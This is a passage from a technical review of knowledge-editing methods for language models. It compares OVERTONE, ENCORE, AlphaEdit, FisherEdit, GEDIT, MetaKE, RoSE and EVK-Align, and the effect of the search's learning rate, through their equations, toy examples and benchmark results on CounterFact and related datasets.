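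Without the stop, most of the gain disappears, because mixing alone still pushes the model towards certainty. If the filter removes nothing, the gradient on the logits is *P* − *t* = λ(*P* − δ), which is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by 0.1.

The per-token stop isn't enough by itself either. When the mixture uses the unedited model's distribution, a hard token is rarely the most probable one in that distribution, so its target stays one-hot throughout. This version is close to ordinary cross-entropy with a stop for each token and recovers only about a third of the gain in portability. The moving target matters because it lets a token stop at a probability well below 95%. Without the filter, however, *M* is always 1 and the loss is usually below the threshold as soon as mixing begins. The edit then stays weak, which fits the low paraphrase score.

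### What the theorems assume

Liu and colleagues also prove that OVERTONE can give a better update direction than cross-entropy. They judge the direction against an ideal retraining in which the new fact replaces the old one in the training data. The proof sets ε to 0, which removes the stop, and shows only that a suitable λ exists. It assumes that pretraining has fully converged and that the gradient from the filtered distribution points in nearly the same direction as the gradient for removing the old fact.

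That last assumption fails when the answer has one token and only the old answer passes the filter. Training towards the filtered distribution then strengthens the old answer, while removing the old fact weakens it, so the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions. The algorithm's check would reject this mixture, but the theorem doesn't include that check.

According to another theorem, OVERTONE disturbs unrelated predictions less. The theorem applies to a single small step and assumes that the gradients of those predictions point in random directions and that the filtered distribution produces a shorter gradient than the new answer does. Under these assumptions, the expected disturbance depends only on the length of the step, so a lower learning rate would reduce it too. The experiments are much better evidence for OVERTONE than the theorems are.

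### ENCORE: stopping when the new answer comes first

ENCORE is for methods that search for a target vector and then write it into the weights. Gupta and colleagues first compared the probabilities that models assign to edited facts and to facts learned before editing. They tested MEMIT, EMMET (a version of ROME for batches of edits) and AlphaEdit (a variant of MEMIT with stronger protection for unrelated knowledge). The table gives average probabilities in percent over 1,000 CounterFact edits, each made separately. The arrows show the effect of ENCORE's stopping rule.

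| | Known facts | EMMET | MEMIT | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 39 | 98 → 47 | 65 → 14 | 98 → 39 |
| Llama-2-7B | 52 | 92 → 59 | 75 → 41 | 84 → 37 |
| Llama-3-8B | 49 | 99 → 61 | 77 → 41 | 75 → 33 |

EMMET leaves Llama-3-8B 99% confident in an edited fact, twice its confidence in facts from its training. MEMIT's excess is smaller but still substantial.

The rule, most-probable early stopping, ends the search once the new answer is the model's top prediction in every training context. With *x<sub>j</sub>* as the random prefixes and *p* as the edit prompt, the condition is

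$$\arg\max_{x} P(x \mid x_j + p) = o^* \quad\text{for every } j$$

The rule depends on rank, whereas KLOD uses a fixed threshold of 85%. *o\** can therefore meet the rule with a probability of only 30%, provided every other answer is less probable. Stopping as soon as *o\** ranks first was not always best, so Gupta and colleagues allow up to five more steps and tune the number for each model, method and dataset. The rule also cuts the time for an EMMET edit to Llama-3-8B from 7.65 seconds to 1.86.

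MEMIT's 14% on GPT-2 XL is well below the model's normal confidence. MEMIT writes its target vectors only approximately, so the edited model may fall short of the probability the search reached, and a search that stops early leaves no margin for this loss.

Over long sequences of edits, the model usually retained weaker edits better than stronger ones. After 10,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B in batches of 100, early stopping raised EMMET's efficacy from 85.03% to 92.96% and its paraphrase score from 75.06% to 86.12%. Gupta and colleagues explain that overly strong edits also damage the facts added by earlier edits.

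### Limiting the growth of the weights

Over 10,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, MEMIT also increased the norm of the edited matrices (a measure of their overall size) to more than ten times its original value, while AlphaEdit doubled it. Because every layer adds its output to the hidden state, larger matrices give the edited layers more influence over the final result. Before editing, layer 8's MLP supplied about 1% of the total length of these added vectors. After the MEMIT edits, it supplied almost 40%, and all five edited layers together supplied 85%.

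Gupta and colleagues call this "importance hacking": the edits succeed partly because the edited layers drown out the rest of the network. They add a penalty on the size of the change to MEMIT's least-squares objective:

$$\mathcal{L}(\hat W) = \lambda_p\|\hat WK_0 - W_0K_0\|^2 + \|\hat WK_1 - V_1\|^2 + \lambda_n\|\hat W - W_0\|_F^2$$

Here *K*<sub>0</sub> holds the keys to protect, and *K*<sub>1</sub> and *V*<sub>1</sub> hold the keys and target vectors of the new facts. The solution is MEMIT's usual formula with one extra term in the inverse:

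$$\Delta = (V_1 - W_0K_1)\,K_1^{T}\,(\lambda_pK_0K_0^{T} + K_1K_1^{T} + \lambda_n I)^{-1}$$

The extra term matters most in directions that ordinary text rarely uses. *K*<sub>0</sub>*K*<sub>0</sub>ᵀ is close to zero there, so MEMIT can make large changes with almost no penalty. Adding λ<sub>n</sub> sets a minimum penalty for a change in any direction. COIN's consistency loss, by contrast, barely penalises changes in rarely used directions.

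These are the CounterFact scores after 10,000 edits, with each part of ENCORE tested separately. Low entropy is a sign of repetitive text.

| | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-2-7B** | | | | |
| MEMIT | 81.04 | 64.67 | 60.95 | 443 |
| Early stopping only | 88.43 | 70.83 | 65.86 | 542 |
| Norm constraint only | 90.94 | 81.31 | 59.73 | 540 |
| ENCORE (both) | 92.57 | 82.64 | 60.43 | 560 |
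| **Llama-3-8B** | | | | |
| MEMIT | 49.68 | 49.29 | 51.31 | 373 |
| Early stopping only | 65.78 | 57.58 | 50.25 | 561 |
| Norm constraint only | 85.72 | 77.08 | 58.45 | 367 |
| ENCORE (both) | 88.77 | 78.19 | 60.07 | 524 |

The norm constraint improves edit success and paraphrase performance more than early stopping does. On Llama-3-8B, however, it leaves the generated text as repetitive as MEMIT does, and early stopping fixes this.

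The gains depend on the model and dataset. On GPT-2 XL, ENCORE's overall CounterFact score is 74.58, against 74.22 for MEMIT. On ZsRE with Llama-3-8B, it lowers efficacy from 96.45% to 93.15% and raises the neighbourhood score by only 0.9 points. The norm constraint also did not help EMMET at any strength that Gupta and colleagues report.

In tests on six tasks with 100 examples each, models edited with ENCORE kept their general abilities through all 10,000 edits. Samples of this size are large enough to detect a collapse but not a loss of a few points.

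Whether a penalty on each change can prevent growth indefinitely is doubtful. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, describe a feedback loop: a larger matrix leads the next search to a longer target vector, and writing that vector enlarges the matrix again. In a simplified version of the update, the squared norm changes with each edit by

$$\|W_n\|^2 - \|W_{n-1}\|^2 = \frac{\|v_{new}\|^2 - \|v_{old}\|^2}{\|k\|^2}$$

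If the new vectors are consistently longer than the old ones, and both grow with the matrix, the matrix's norm increases roughly exponentially. Limiting the update slows this growth but doesn't fix the length of the vector. The proposed remedy is to rescale every target vector to the average length found on the unedited model. For MEMIT on Llama-3-8B, making one edit at a time, this delayed collapse from about 400 edits to 1,500. It didn't change the efficacy of single edits, so this feedback loop is a problem in long sequences and doesn't explain overfitting after one edit. *The Labyrinth and the Thread* (2026) questions whether stable sequential editing needs such complex regularisers.

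### The rest of the probability

With a cap on confidence, the loss no longer rewards making the new answer certain, but it does not specify how the model should spread the remaining probability. If "Steve Jobs" has 85% probability after the edit prompt, the other 15% could stay with "Bill Gates" and other plausible founders or move to unrelated words. A loss that depends only on the probability of "Steve Jobs" is the same in both cases.

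Jeong and colleagues tested how much this matters by adding the parts of KLOD one at a time. These are their results in percent after 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B:

| Loss | Paraphrase | Locality |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, no cap | 55.83 | 1.87 |
| Cap at 85% | 61.73 | 2.02 |
| Cap, with the predictions inside the prompt preserved | 52.70 | 9.15 |
| Cap, with the proportions among other answers preserved | 52.05 | 41.30 |
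| Cap, with both preserved | 47.37 | 44.75 |
| Both preserved, cap raised to almost 100% | 62.35 | 19.48 |

The cap alone barely improves locality. Preserving the other predictions with practically no cap gives nearly ten times the locality at about the same paraphrase score. When those predictions are also preserved, lowering the cap from almost 100% to 85% more than doubles locality but reduces the paraphrase score by 15 points.

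They also reran OVERTONE, using their own implementation because its designers had released no official code. Its locality on CounterFact was 1.83%, no better than cross-entropy. Only 1.3% of the new answers in that test have more than one token, so OVERTONE had almost no uneven learning to correct. But it also did no better on ZsRE, where 77% have several tokens, scoring 51.00% against 51.24% for cross-entropy. Both tests involve training on thousands of facts together, so the results don't contradict the gains for single edits, but they suggest that those gains depend heavily on the training setup.

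OVERTONE's target gives some guidance about the other answers because it includes the model's own predictions. However, these predictions come from the current model, so the target changes as the weights change. Jeong and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the edited and unedited models' distributions over the other answers after 3,000 edits. It was 8.68 for OVERTONE, 8.97 for cross-entropy and 0.15 for KLOD.

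ENCORE always uses its cap together with MEMIT's least-squares step, which already protects the edited layers' outputs for ordinary text. However, that protection is averaged over Wikipedia, so it guarantees little for any one subject. The neighbourhood score also doesn't cover other questions about the edited subject, where MEMIT overfits most, and Gupta and colleagues did not test these separately.

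## AlphaEdit and its successors: protecting unrelated knowledge when the weights change

A poor weight update can undo whatever the constraints on the search for a target vector achieved, so the second stage of an edit, which writes that vector into the weights, has constraints of its own. MEMIT-style methods minimise

$$\|(W+\Delta)K_1 - V_1\|^2 + \|(W+\Delta)K_0 - V_0\|^2$$

where *K*<sub>1</sub> and *V*<sub>1</sub> again belong to the new facts, and *K*<sub>0</sub> and *V*<sub>0</sub> to Wikipedia text. The original weights already satisfy *WK*<sub>0</sub> = *V*<sub>0</sub>, so the second term is simply ‖Δ*K*<sub>0</sub>‖², the change in the layer's output for ordinary text. This is also a constraint on intermediate representations. Unlike SRC, which acts on the state at the edited subject, it acts on the states at everything else. (COIN's consistency loss is a relative of it for fine-tuning.)

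### AlphaEdit's projection

The two terms compete, and Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, argue that MEMIT gives too much weight to the first. They drop the second term and restrict the update to directions that ordinary text doesn't use. To find these, they compute the eigenvectors of *K*<sub>0</sub>*K*<sub>0</sub>ᵀ, keep those with eigenvalues below 0.01 as the columns of a matrix *Û*, and set *P* = *ÛÛ*ᵀ. Any update of the form Δ*P* then leaves the outputs for *K*<sub>0</sub> almost unchanged, whatever Δ is. AlphaEdit minimises

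$$\|(W+\Delta P)K_1 - V_1\|^2 + \|\Delta P\|^2 + \|\Delta P K_p\|^2$$

The second term keeps the update small, and the third protects earlier edits, whose keys are in *K<sub>p</sub>*.

A toy example shows what the projection does. Suppose that keys have three entries, the layer returns a single number, and *W* = (1, 2, 0). Ordinary text mentions Amazon and Google, whose keys never use the third entry. Microsoft's key does, and the edit has to raise its output from 1 to 3. The smallest change to *W* that achieves this is (1, 0, 1). AlphaEdit's projection is

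$$P = \begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\0&0&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

which allows changes only to the third weight, so the update becomes (0, 0, 2).

| Subject | Key | Output before | Smallest update | Projected update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | (1, 0, 1) | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Amazon | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Google | (1, 1, 0) | 3 | 4 | 3 |

The table leaves out the penalty on ‖Δ*P*‖². With that penalty, AlphaEdit would move the output only halfway to the target, to 2. If Microsoft's key had no third entry, the projection would block the edit altogether.

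Like ROME's update, AlphaEdit's protects other subjects but not Microsoft's other properties, which still depend on the target vector.

After 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B in batches of 100, AlphaEdit had an efficacy of 98.90%, a paraphrase score of 94.22% and a neighbourhood score of 67.88%. MEMIT's scores were 65.65%, 64.65% and 51.56%. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) reproduced these AlphaEdit scores to within about a point. The study also found that performance held for up to 3,000 edits but declined after about 5,000, and that long sequences of edits weakened the models' refusals on a safety benchmark. On the small Llama-3.2-1B, 2,000 edits cut the neighbourhood score from 85.12% to 59.97%.

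One reason for the decline is that the keys in *K*<sub>0</sub> have small components in the directions AlphaEdit treats as unused. Liu, Liu and Li (2026) point out in *BetaEdit* that *K*<sub>0</sub>*K*<sub>0</sub>ᵀ typically has no zero eigenvalues, only small ones that AlphaEdit treats as zero. Suppose that ordinary text in the toy example also mentions Apple, with the key (1, 0, 0.05). The smallest eigenvalue is then about 0.001, below the cut-off, and the same edit shifts the outputs for Amazon and Apple by about 0.05 each. Such errors can add up over many edits. Over 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, the change in the layer's outputs for *K*<sub>0</sub> kept growing under AlphaEdit and often exceeded the change under MEMIT. BetaEdit keeps the projection and adds back the ‖Δ*K*<sub>0</sub>‖² penalty.

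*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* treats AlphaEdit as the limiting case of MEMIT's objective in which the weight on old knowledge becomes infinite. In its tests on Llama-3-8B, both methods failed after 2,000 sequential edits, while solving for all the edits jointly still worked at 10,000. The paper derives a sequential update that matches the joint solution at every step, apart from rounding errors.

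### FisherEdit: is the projection doing the work?

*FisherEdit*, from October 2026, first examines AlphaEdit's projection matrix, *P*. On Llama-3-8B, only a few dozen of more than 14,000 directions exceed AlphaEdit's cut-off. The default *P* is therefore almost the identity matrix, and multiplying an update by it changes very little.

FisherEdit then tested AlphaEdit without the projection, keeping the weight λ on the size penalty the same. Across most of the range of λ, the two versions had nearly identical efficacy, paraphrase and neighbourhood scores. Changing λ with the projection in place had a much larger effect. At λ = 0.00001, the updates grew by many orders of magnitude over the sequence and all three scores collapsed, while at 0.001 or more the updates stayed bounded.

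Strengthening the projection didn't make the original idea work. Lowering the cut-off so that *P* removed more directions raised the neighbourhood score, but efficacy and paraphrase scores fell sharply. The edit depends on the same directions that ordinary text uses, as it would if the Microsoft key had a very small third entry.

This is good evidence that AlphaEdit depends on its size penalty, but the projection may still help a little. At λ = 0.001, AlphaEdit has a neighbourhood score of 74.95%. A version with the same penalty and no projection, from another of the paper's ablations, scores 72.22%, with almost the same efficacy and paraphrase scores. Raising λ from 0.001 to 1 changes AlphaEdit's neighbourhood score by only 1.7 points. So λ is the main control mostly because editing fails when it is too small. Once editing is stable, the projection seems to matter about as much as λ.

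FisherEdit drops the projection and makes the size penalty depend on the weight:

$$\|\Delta K_1 - E\|^2 + \|\Delta K_p\|^2 + \lambda\sum_{i,j}F_{ij}\,\Delta_{ij}^2$$

*E* is the gap that the update has to close. *F<sub>ij</sub>* is the average squared gradient of the model's loss with respect to weight *ij*, which the researchers estimate from 1,000 questions in MMLU, a general-knowledge test. If a small change to a weight would affect the model's answers strongly, changing it is expensive. For small updates, and ignoring interactions between weights, this penalty approximates a familiar quantity:

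$$D_{KL}\big(P_{W}\,\|\,P_{W+\Delta}\big) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j}F_{ij}\,\Delta_{ij}^2$$

FisherEdit thus approximates an output constraint with a penalty on weights. It covers general questions but not questions about the edited subject in particular.

The table compares default AlphaEdit with FisherEdit after 975 CounterFact edits, in percent.

| | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood |
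|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 99.79 → 99.90 | 90.15 → 90.92 | 73.25 → 75.68 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100.00 → 99.90 | 64.15 → 71.08 | 66.36 → 66.66 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 99.48 → 99.38 | 75.84 → 79.53 | 72.76 → 73.33 |

FisherEdit's gains over AlphaEdit are modest. With a better choice of λ, AlphaEdit's average over the three scores comes within 0.3 to 1.9 points of FisherEdit's. When the researchers repeated the Llama test with three random orders of edits, FisherEdit's neighbourhood advantage almost disappeared (73.91% against 73.75%), while its paraphrase advantage was 2.5 points. Its clearest practical benefit is speed, since preparing the penalty takes 18 minutes, compared with 10.8 hours of preparation for AlphaEdit.

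The results on RippleEdits are more informative about editing overfit, because that dataset tests whether other facts about the edited subject survive. AlphaEdit scores 33.39% on Olmo-3-7B, meaning the edit target is more probable than the correct answer on about two thirds of these questions. FisherEdit raises the score to 42.28% on Olmo-3-7B, and from AlphaEdit's 45.67% to 51.12% on Mistral-7B. These gains are larger than those on CounterFact, but the edited models still fail about half of these questions or more.

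### Protecting a core subspace

A November 2026 method called GEDIT returns to projection, with a more deliberate choice of what to protect. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization*, model a key as an average vector *b*, plus variation in a few shared directions *U*, plus independent noise in each entry. The expected disturbance to ordinary text is then

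$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\Delta k\|^2 = \|\Delta U\|_F^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Delta\,\bar D\,\Delta^{T}\big), \qquad \bar D = bb^{T} + D$$

where *D* holds the noise variances. GEDIT forbids any change along *U*, choosing enough directions to cover a set share of the keys' variance (85%, for example), and puts an ordinary penalty of strength μ on the rest.

GEDIT also sets μ separately for each edit. It relaxes the penalty when the subject's key lies mostly in directions that ordinary text uses heavily, because those edits are hard, and tightens the penalty when the key lies in directions it uses little. This may be why a strict projection works in GEDIT, even though a stronger version of AlphaEdit's projection made too many edits fail.

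The researchers made 10,000 sequential edits to GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama-3-8B, in batches of 1, 20 and 200. They report that every competing method collapsed or deteriorated badly in at least one setting, while GEDIT kept edit success and locality high in all of them. Adding GEDIT's two parts to MEMIT and AlphaEdit improved those methods too.

### Targets that the weights can't reach

An easy edit and a hard one differ in how much of the target vector ends up in the weights. Write *r* = *v\** − *Wk\** for the change that the search asks for. *MetaKE* shows that, for a single edit, MEMIT and AlphaEdit produce only a fraction of it:

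$$r_{written} = \frac{\rho}{1+\rho}\;r$$

The number ρ depends on the key and the constraints on the weights. For AlphaEdit, it equals ‖*Pk\**‖² when no edits have been made yet. In the toy example ρ is 1, so the full method stops halfway.

The fraction of the requested change that the update writes varies between edits, so scaling up every request by the same factor would not fully correct the shortfall. With ρ = 0.5 the update writes a third of the change, and with ρ = 2 it writes two thirds. Across 500 requests, the 95th percentile of ρ was four to five times the 5th percentile on CounterFact, and 49 times on ZsRE.

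This complicates every constraint on the search, because a vector that gives "Steve Jobs" a sensible probability during the search can leave that probability too low once the weights contain only a third of the vector. The right strength for a constraint may also differ between edits. MetaKE varied the weight on a KL penalty in MEMIT's search from 0.008 to 0.5 and found that edits with a high ρ succeeded most often at a much smaller weight than edits with a low ρ.

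MetaKE adds a correction between the two stages:

1. Start from the target vector that the ordinary search found.
2. Compute the weight change that this target would produce in the last edited layer, using AlphaEdit's closed-form solution.
3. Run the model with that provisional change. Measure the loss on the new fact, the drift on unrelated prompts, and the distance from the original target.
4. Adjust the target to lower the total, taking the gradient through the closed-form solution, and repeat for 15 steps.
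5. Make the real edit with the corrected target.

Step 3 checks the new weights, which LTI does not do. The check is approximate because it simulates only one layer. In a test on 100 edits, the approximate gradient pointed in broadly the same direction as the exact one for 96 of them.

After 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B, MetaKE raised AlphaEdit's paraphrase score from 86.21% to 97.95% and its neighbourhood score from 77.16% to 78.75%. Its lead over the best competitor, the variant AlphaEdit-BLUE, was only 0.4 points on paraphrase and 1.6 on neighbourhood. On ZsRE, a version of MetaKE whose simulated update ignores the projection and earlier edits kept about 60% of the gains in efficacy and paraphrase scores, so more of the benefit comes from refining the target on a simulated edit than from modelling the constraints precisely.

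### When a new wording changes the key

Even if an update writes a target vector in full, the model may not retrieve it when a user phrases the question differently. Liu, Si and colleagues (2026) studied edits to several relations of one subject, such as Apple's chief executive and its headquarters, in *Beyond the Covariance Trap*. Both edits share the subject's key, so an existing method, MEMIT-Merge, searches for one target vector that produces both answers. The edited models recalled the facts when prompted in the form used for editing, but often failed when the same question was phrased as an instruction.

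The researchers blame the covariance matrix *C*, which is computed from Wikipedia text. MEMIT's formula inverts *C* + *KK*ᵀ. *C* is small in directions that ordinary text rarely uses, so its inverse is large there and the update is very sensitive to those directions. For example, if the key is *k* = (1, 0.1) and *C* is diagonal with entries 1 and 0.01, MEMIT writes two thirds of the requested change. If a new wording shifts the key to (1, 0.05), the layer returns only half of the requested change, a quarter less than before. With the identity matrix in place of *C*, the same shift reduces the returned change by only about 0.5%.

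In Qwen2.5-7B, a subject's keys under different wordings had cosine similarities of 0.88 to 0.92, so rewording shifted them only slightly. The edited layer's output still moved by 26.1 on average with the covariance matrix, compared with 17.4 with the identity. The researchers also measured how much random noise the target vector could absorb before the model lost the new answer. For joint edits, this tolerance was 23.3, which is above the average shift with the identity but below the one with the covariance matrix.

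The measurements are more convincing than the proof. The proof assumes that changes in wording are orthogonal to the edited keys after *C*<sup>−1</sup> rescales the space. Under that assumption, the update wouldn't respond to those changes at all, so it couldn't amplify them. The comparison with the tolerance is also only suggestive, because a shift in wording isn't random noise.

For a single fact the tolerance was 92.9, so rewording should rarely break an ordinary edit in this way. The drop from 92.9 to 23.3 may matter more for editing overfit. Zhang and colleagues reduced overfitting by adding true facts about the subject to the search. This also requires one vector to work for several relations, which could make it similarly fragile.

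The proposed method, RoSE, replaces *C* with the identity matrix and averages the search's gradients over several phrasings of each fact. On instructions, its efficacy was 86.7% on Qwen2.5-7B and 87.3% on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 75.5% and 75.1% for MEMIT-Merge. Locality fell by half a point or less. The researchers attribute the small size of this drop to different subjects having nearly orthogonal keys (their average similarity was 0.04 in one comparison). Removing either part of RoSE lowered its scores.

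If AlphaEdit's projection is close to the identity, its update has nearly the form that RoSE recommends, which drops the covariance matrix *C*, so it should also beat MEMIT when several facts share a subject. It does on Qwen (63.8% efficacy against 50.5%) but not on Llama (34.3% against 35.9%), so dropping *C* is evidently not enough by itself. ENCORE's norm constraint, which keeps *C*, is a milder remedy for the same sensitivity.

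### EVK-Align: protecting the neighbourhood of the edit

Wikipedia keys and MMLU questions represent a model's general knowledge, very little of which is close to any one edit. In *Beyond Local Edits*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) generate nearby test points without writing new questions. They add Gaussian noise to the input vectors for the edit prompt's subject tokens, its relation tokens, or all its tokens. The noisy vectors don't correspond to an actual sentence, but the model can process them like any other input.

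Their plug-in constraint, EVK-Align, returns to the first stage and adds a term to the search:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{edit} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_{KL}\big(P(\cdot\mid\hat x_i)\,\big\|\,P_{\delta}(\cdot\mid\hat x_i)\big)$$

Here *x̂<sub>i</sub>* is a noisy prompt, *P* is the unedited model, and *P*<sub>δ</sub> is the model with the trial change δ. The loss aligns the two models' next-token distributions, so it is an output constraint like ODC. Unlike ODC, it applies to noisy prompts near the edit prompt instead of the edit prompt itself, and its reference is the unedited model, which lacks the new fact. To save time, the loss compares only the 10 most likely tokens early in the search and the 50 most likely later.

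Adding EVK-Align to AlphaEdit had these effects after 1,000 CounterFact edits:

| | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 95.10 → 94.05 | 70.08 → 72.31 |
| GPT-J | 95.50 → 94.35 | 78.64 → 80.52 |
| Llama-3-8B | 91.80 → 90.35 | 77.24 → 80.04 |

The neighbourhood score, which the paper calls specificity, rises by two to three points, and the paraphrase score falls by one to one and a half. On ZsRE, specificity changes by less than half a point. The researchers also measured the cosine similarity between the final hidden states before and after editing on noisy prompts, and EVK-Align raised the average by one to two points. Because that test uses the same kind of noise as the loss, a larger gain would not have been surprising.

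With very little noise, a noisy prompt is almost identical to the edit prompt, and the unedited model still outputs "Bill Gates" for it, so the penalty works against the edit. On Llama-3-8B, reducing the standard deviation of the noise from 0.5 to 0.1 raised the neighbourhood score from 77.65% to 80.32%, but lowered efficacy from 99.10% to 98.60% and the paraphrase score from 90.90% to 90.15%. Raising λ from 0.1 to 1 had a similar effect.

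Noise on the relation's tokens is the most relevant to editing overfit, because it keeps the subject "Microsoft" and changes the relation. ROME and MEMIT fail most often on questions of that kind. But a noisy version of "is founded by" is not the same as "is headquartered in", and neither CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts nor the noisy-prompt test measures how often the edited model answers "Steve Jobs" to a real question about the company.

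## The 2026 test in which a lower learning rate beat the constraints

Most constraints on the search for a target vector don't change the search's settings. In October 2026, Ye and colleagues kept MEMIT's loss and instead changed the search's learning rate and how long it runs. On Llama-3.1-8B, plain MEMIT with a learning rate of 0.01 overfitted less than MEMIT-LTI with the usual rate of 0.5. Xiaotian Ye, Mengqi Zhang and Shu Wu worked on both this paper and the LTI paper, so they were criticising their own method.

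### How a rate of 0.5 produces oversized vectors

ROME and MEMIT search for the target vector with Adam, a version of gradient descent that rescales the gradient of each entry separately. On the first step, this rescaling removes the size of the gradient *g* and leaves only its sign. With η as the learning rate, entry *i* of the vector changes by

$$\delta_i = -\eta\,\frac{g_i}{|g_i|+\epsilon} \approx -\eta\,\text{sign}(g_i)$$

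where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. At a rate of 0.5, every entry moves by about 0.5, whether it strongly affects the new answer or hardly affects it at all. A hidden state in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 entries, so the first step has a length of about 0.5 × √4096 = 32. At a rate of 0.01 it is 0.64. Over a whole search, an entry can move by roughly the rate times the number of steps, which is 12.5 for 25 steps at 0.5 but only 1 for 100 steps at 0.01.

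The edited-fact loss does not reverse unnecessary movement. Suppose one large step makes "Steve Jobs" nearly certain and also shifts a thousand entries that barely affect that answer. The loss and its gradient are then close to zero, so those entries stay shifted. The shifts may still affect how later layers handle other questions about Microsoft.

The clamp is supposed to limit the damage, but according to *μKE* (2025), a paper about editing longer texts, it also makes the search harder because it changes Adam's dynamics. Adam sets the size of its next step from past gradients and doesn't adjust for the clamp having just shortened the vector, so it can overshoot the limit repeatedly.

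Ye and colleagues collected the final subject representations for 1,031 EVOKE edits and compared their lengths with those from the unedited model. Without the clamp, a learning rate of 0.5 produced extremely long vectors. The clamp shortened them but left them clearly outside the normal range. Lowering the learning rate to 0.01 was enough to make their lengths similar to the unedited model's.

The clamp's poor performance is less surprising given its setting. Ye and colleagues used a factor of 4, which allows a change up to four times as long as the original state. A change at that limit makes the new state three to five times as long as the original, depending on the direction of the change (√(1 + 4²), or about 4.1 times, if it is perpendicular to the original state). The new state can also point in any direction.

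Earlier work used much tighter clamps. The last column of the table below gives the length of the new state relative to the original when the change is perpendicular to the original and as large as the clamp allows. Two rows come from the baseline settings listed in *SCAN* (2026), a paper on long sequences of edits.

| Source | Method and model | Rate | Steps | Clamp | Relative length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
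| Meng and colleagues | MEMIT, GPT-NeoX | 0.5 | 20 | 0.3 | 1.04 |
| Meng and colleagues | MEMIT, GPT-J | 0.5 | 25 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* | MEMIT, LLaMA | 0.5 | 25 | 0.9 | 1.35 |
| *SCAN* | MEMIT, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.5 | 25 | 4 | 4.12 |
| *SCAN* | AlphaEdit, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 25 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| Ye and colleagues | MEMIT and MEMIT-LTI, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.5 | 25 | 4 | 4.12 |
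| Ye and colleagues | MEMIT at a low rate, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.01 | 100 | 4 | 4.12 |

Ye and colleagues write that most methods descended from ROME, including AlphaEdit, adopted the high learning rate without questioning it. This is only partly true of AlphaEdit, for which Fang and colleagues used a rate of 0.5 on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J but 0.1 on Llama-3-8B. MEMIT has kept the high rate, while its constraints have weakened. The weight decay that pulls the vector towards smaller values is 0.5 in the older GPT-J settings but 0.001 in SCAN's.

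With the original clamp of 0.75, even a rate of 0.5 can't make the new state more than 1.75 times as long as the old one. This tighter clamp might therefore have fixed much of the length problem without a change of rate. It probably wouldn't have stopped the overfitting, though, because a vector of fairly normal length can still point in a bad direction. MEMIT used the same clamp on GPT-J in the original EVOKE tests, and it still favoured the edit target on about 82% of other questions about the subject.

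*Keys to Robust Edits* (2024) had already found unusually large value vectors in Llama-2-7B after ROME edits, which it called "loud". According to its analysis, a value has to be large to change the output for its own key and for more distant keys, but the same size can disturb unrelated keys nearby. The edits made at the lower learning rate count against the first part of this explanation, because they succeeded with vectors of normal length.

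Averages over general text can hide the problem. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how far a single edit moved the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B across 100,000 inputs. At layer 5, the average shift was 1.24 for MEMIT and 1.28 for ROME, and the largest was about 2.2. The paper calls these shifts generally small. They were presumably small because few, if any, of the inputs mentioned the edited subject.

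### What the comparison with LTI leaves open

Ye and colleagues compared low-rate MEMIT with MEMIT-LTI on five EVOKE measures: efficacy and the four overfit tasks. LTI, which uses three losses, had clearly reduced overfitting in its original tests. Low-rate MEMIT, which changes only two numbers, did better on all five measures.

The comparison omits the paraphrase score, although EVOKE includes it. This score is the most likely to reveal an edit that is simply weaker, and LTI itself lost three to five points on it. Efficacy is too lenient a test to replace it. If large values help an edit reach more distant keys, as *Keys to Robust Edits* suggests, low-rate edits might also carry over less well to reworded questions.

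The number of steps also rose from 25 to 100. This probably doesn't explain the gain, since Gupta and colleagues generally got better results from shorter searches. Ye and colleagues added steps so that the slower search could converge. At a rate of 0.01, 25 steps would let each entry move by only about 0.25.

A bigger gap is that they never ran LTI at the low rate. A full test of the constraints would need four versions:

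| | Rate 0.5, 25 steps | Rate 0.01, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Plain MEMIT | Tested | Tested |
| MEMIT-LTI | Tested | Not tested |

Write *O* for the overfit rate. The benefit of the lower rate for plain MEMIT is

$$R = O_{plain}^{0.5} - O_{plain}^{0.01}$$

and the benefit of LTI's constraints at the usual rate is

$$B^{0.5} = O_{plain}^{0.5} - O_{LTI}^{0.5}$$

Ye and colleagues compared the two versions on the diagonal of the table. The difference between those is

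$$O_{LTI}^{0.5} - O_{plain}^{0.01} = R - B^{0.5}$$

Low-rate MEMIT won, so *R* is larger than *B*<sup>0.5</sup>: lowering the rate helped more than adding the constraints. Whether the constraints still help once the rate is low depends on a different quantity, which nobody has measured:

$$B^{0.01} = O_{plain}^{0.01} - O_{LTI}^{0.01}$$

Suppose the overfit rate on subject questions is 73% for plain MEMIT, 60% for MEMIT-LTI and 40% for low-rate MEMIT. (The first figure is close to the real one, and the other two are invented.) If low-rate LTI scored 25%, the constraints would be well worth having. If it scored 40%, they would be redundant, and if it scored 50%, they would be harmful. The published result is compatible with any of these scores.

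At a lower learning rate, ODC would have a better chance of working because smaller steps would be less likely to overshoot the shallow minimum it creates. SRC should also be easier to satisfy when the hidden state isn't four times its normal length. But if a low rate already keeps that state close to normal, SRC may have little left to correct.

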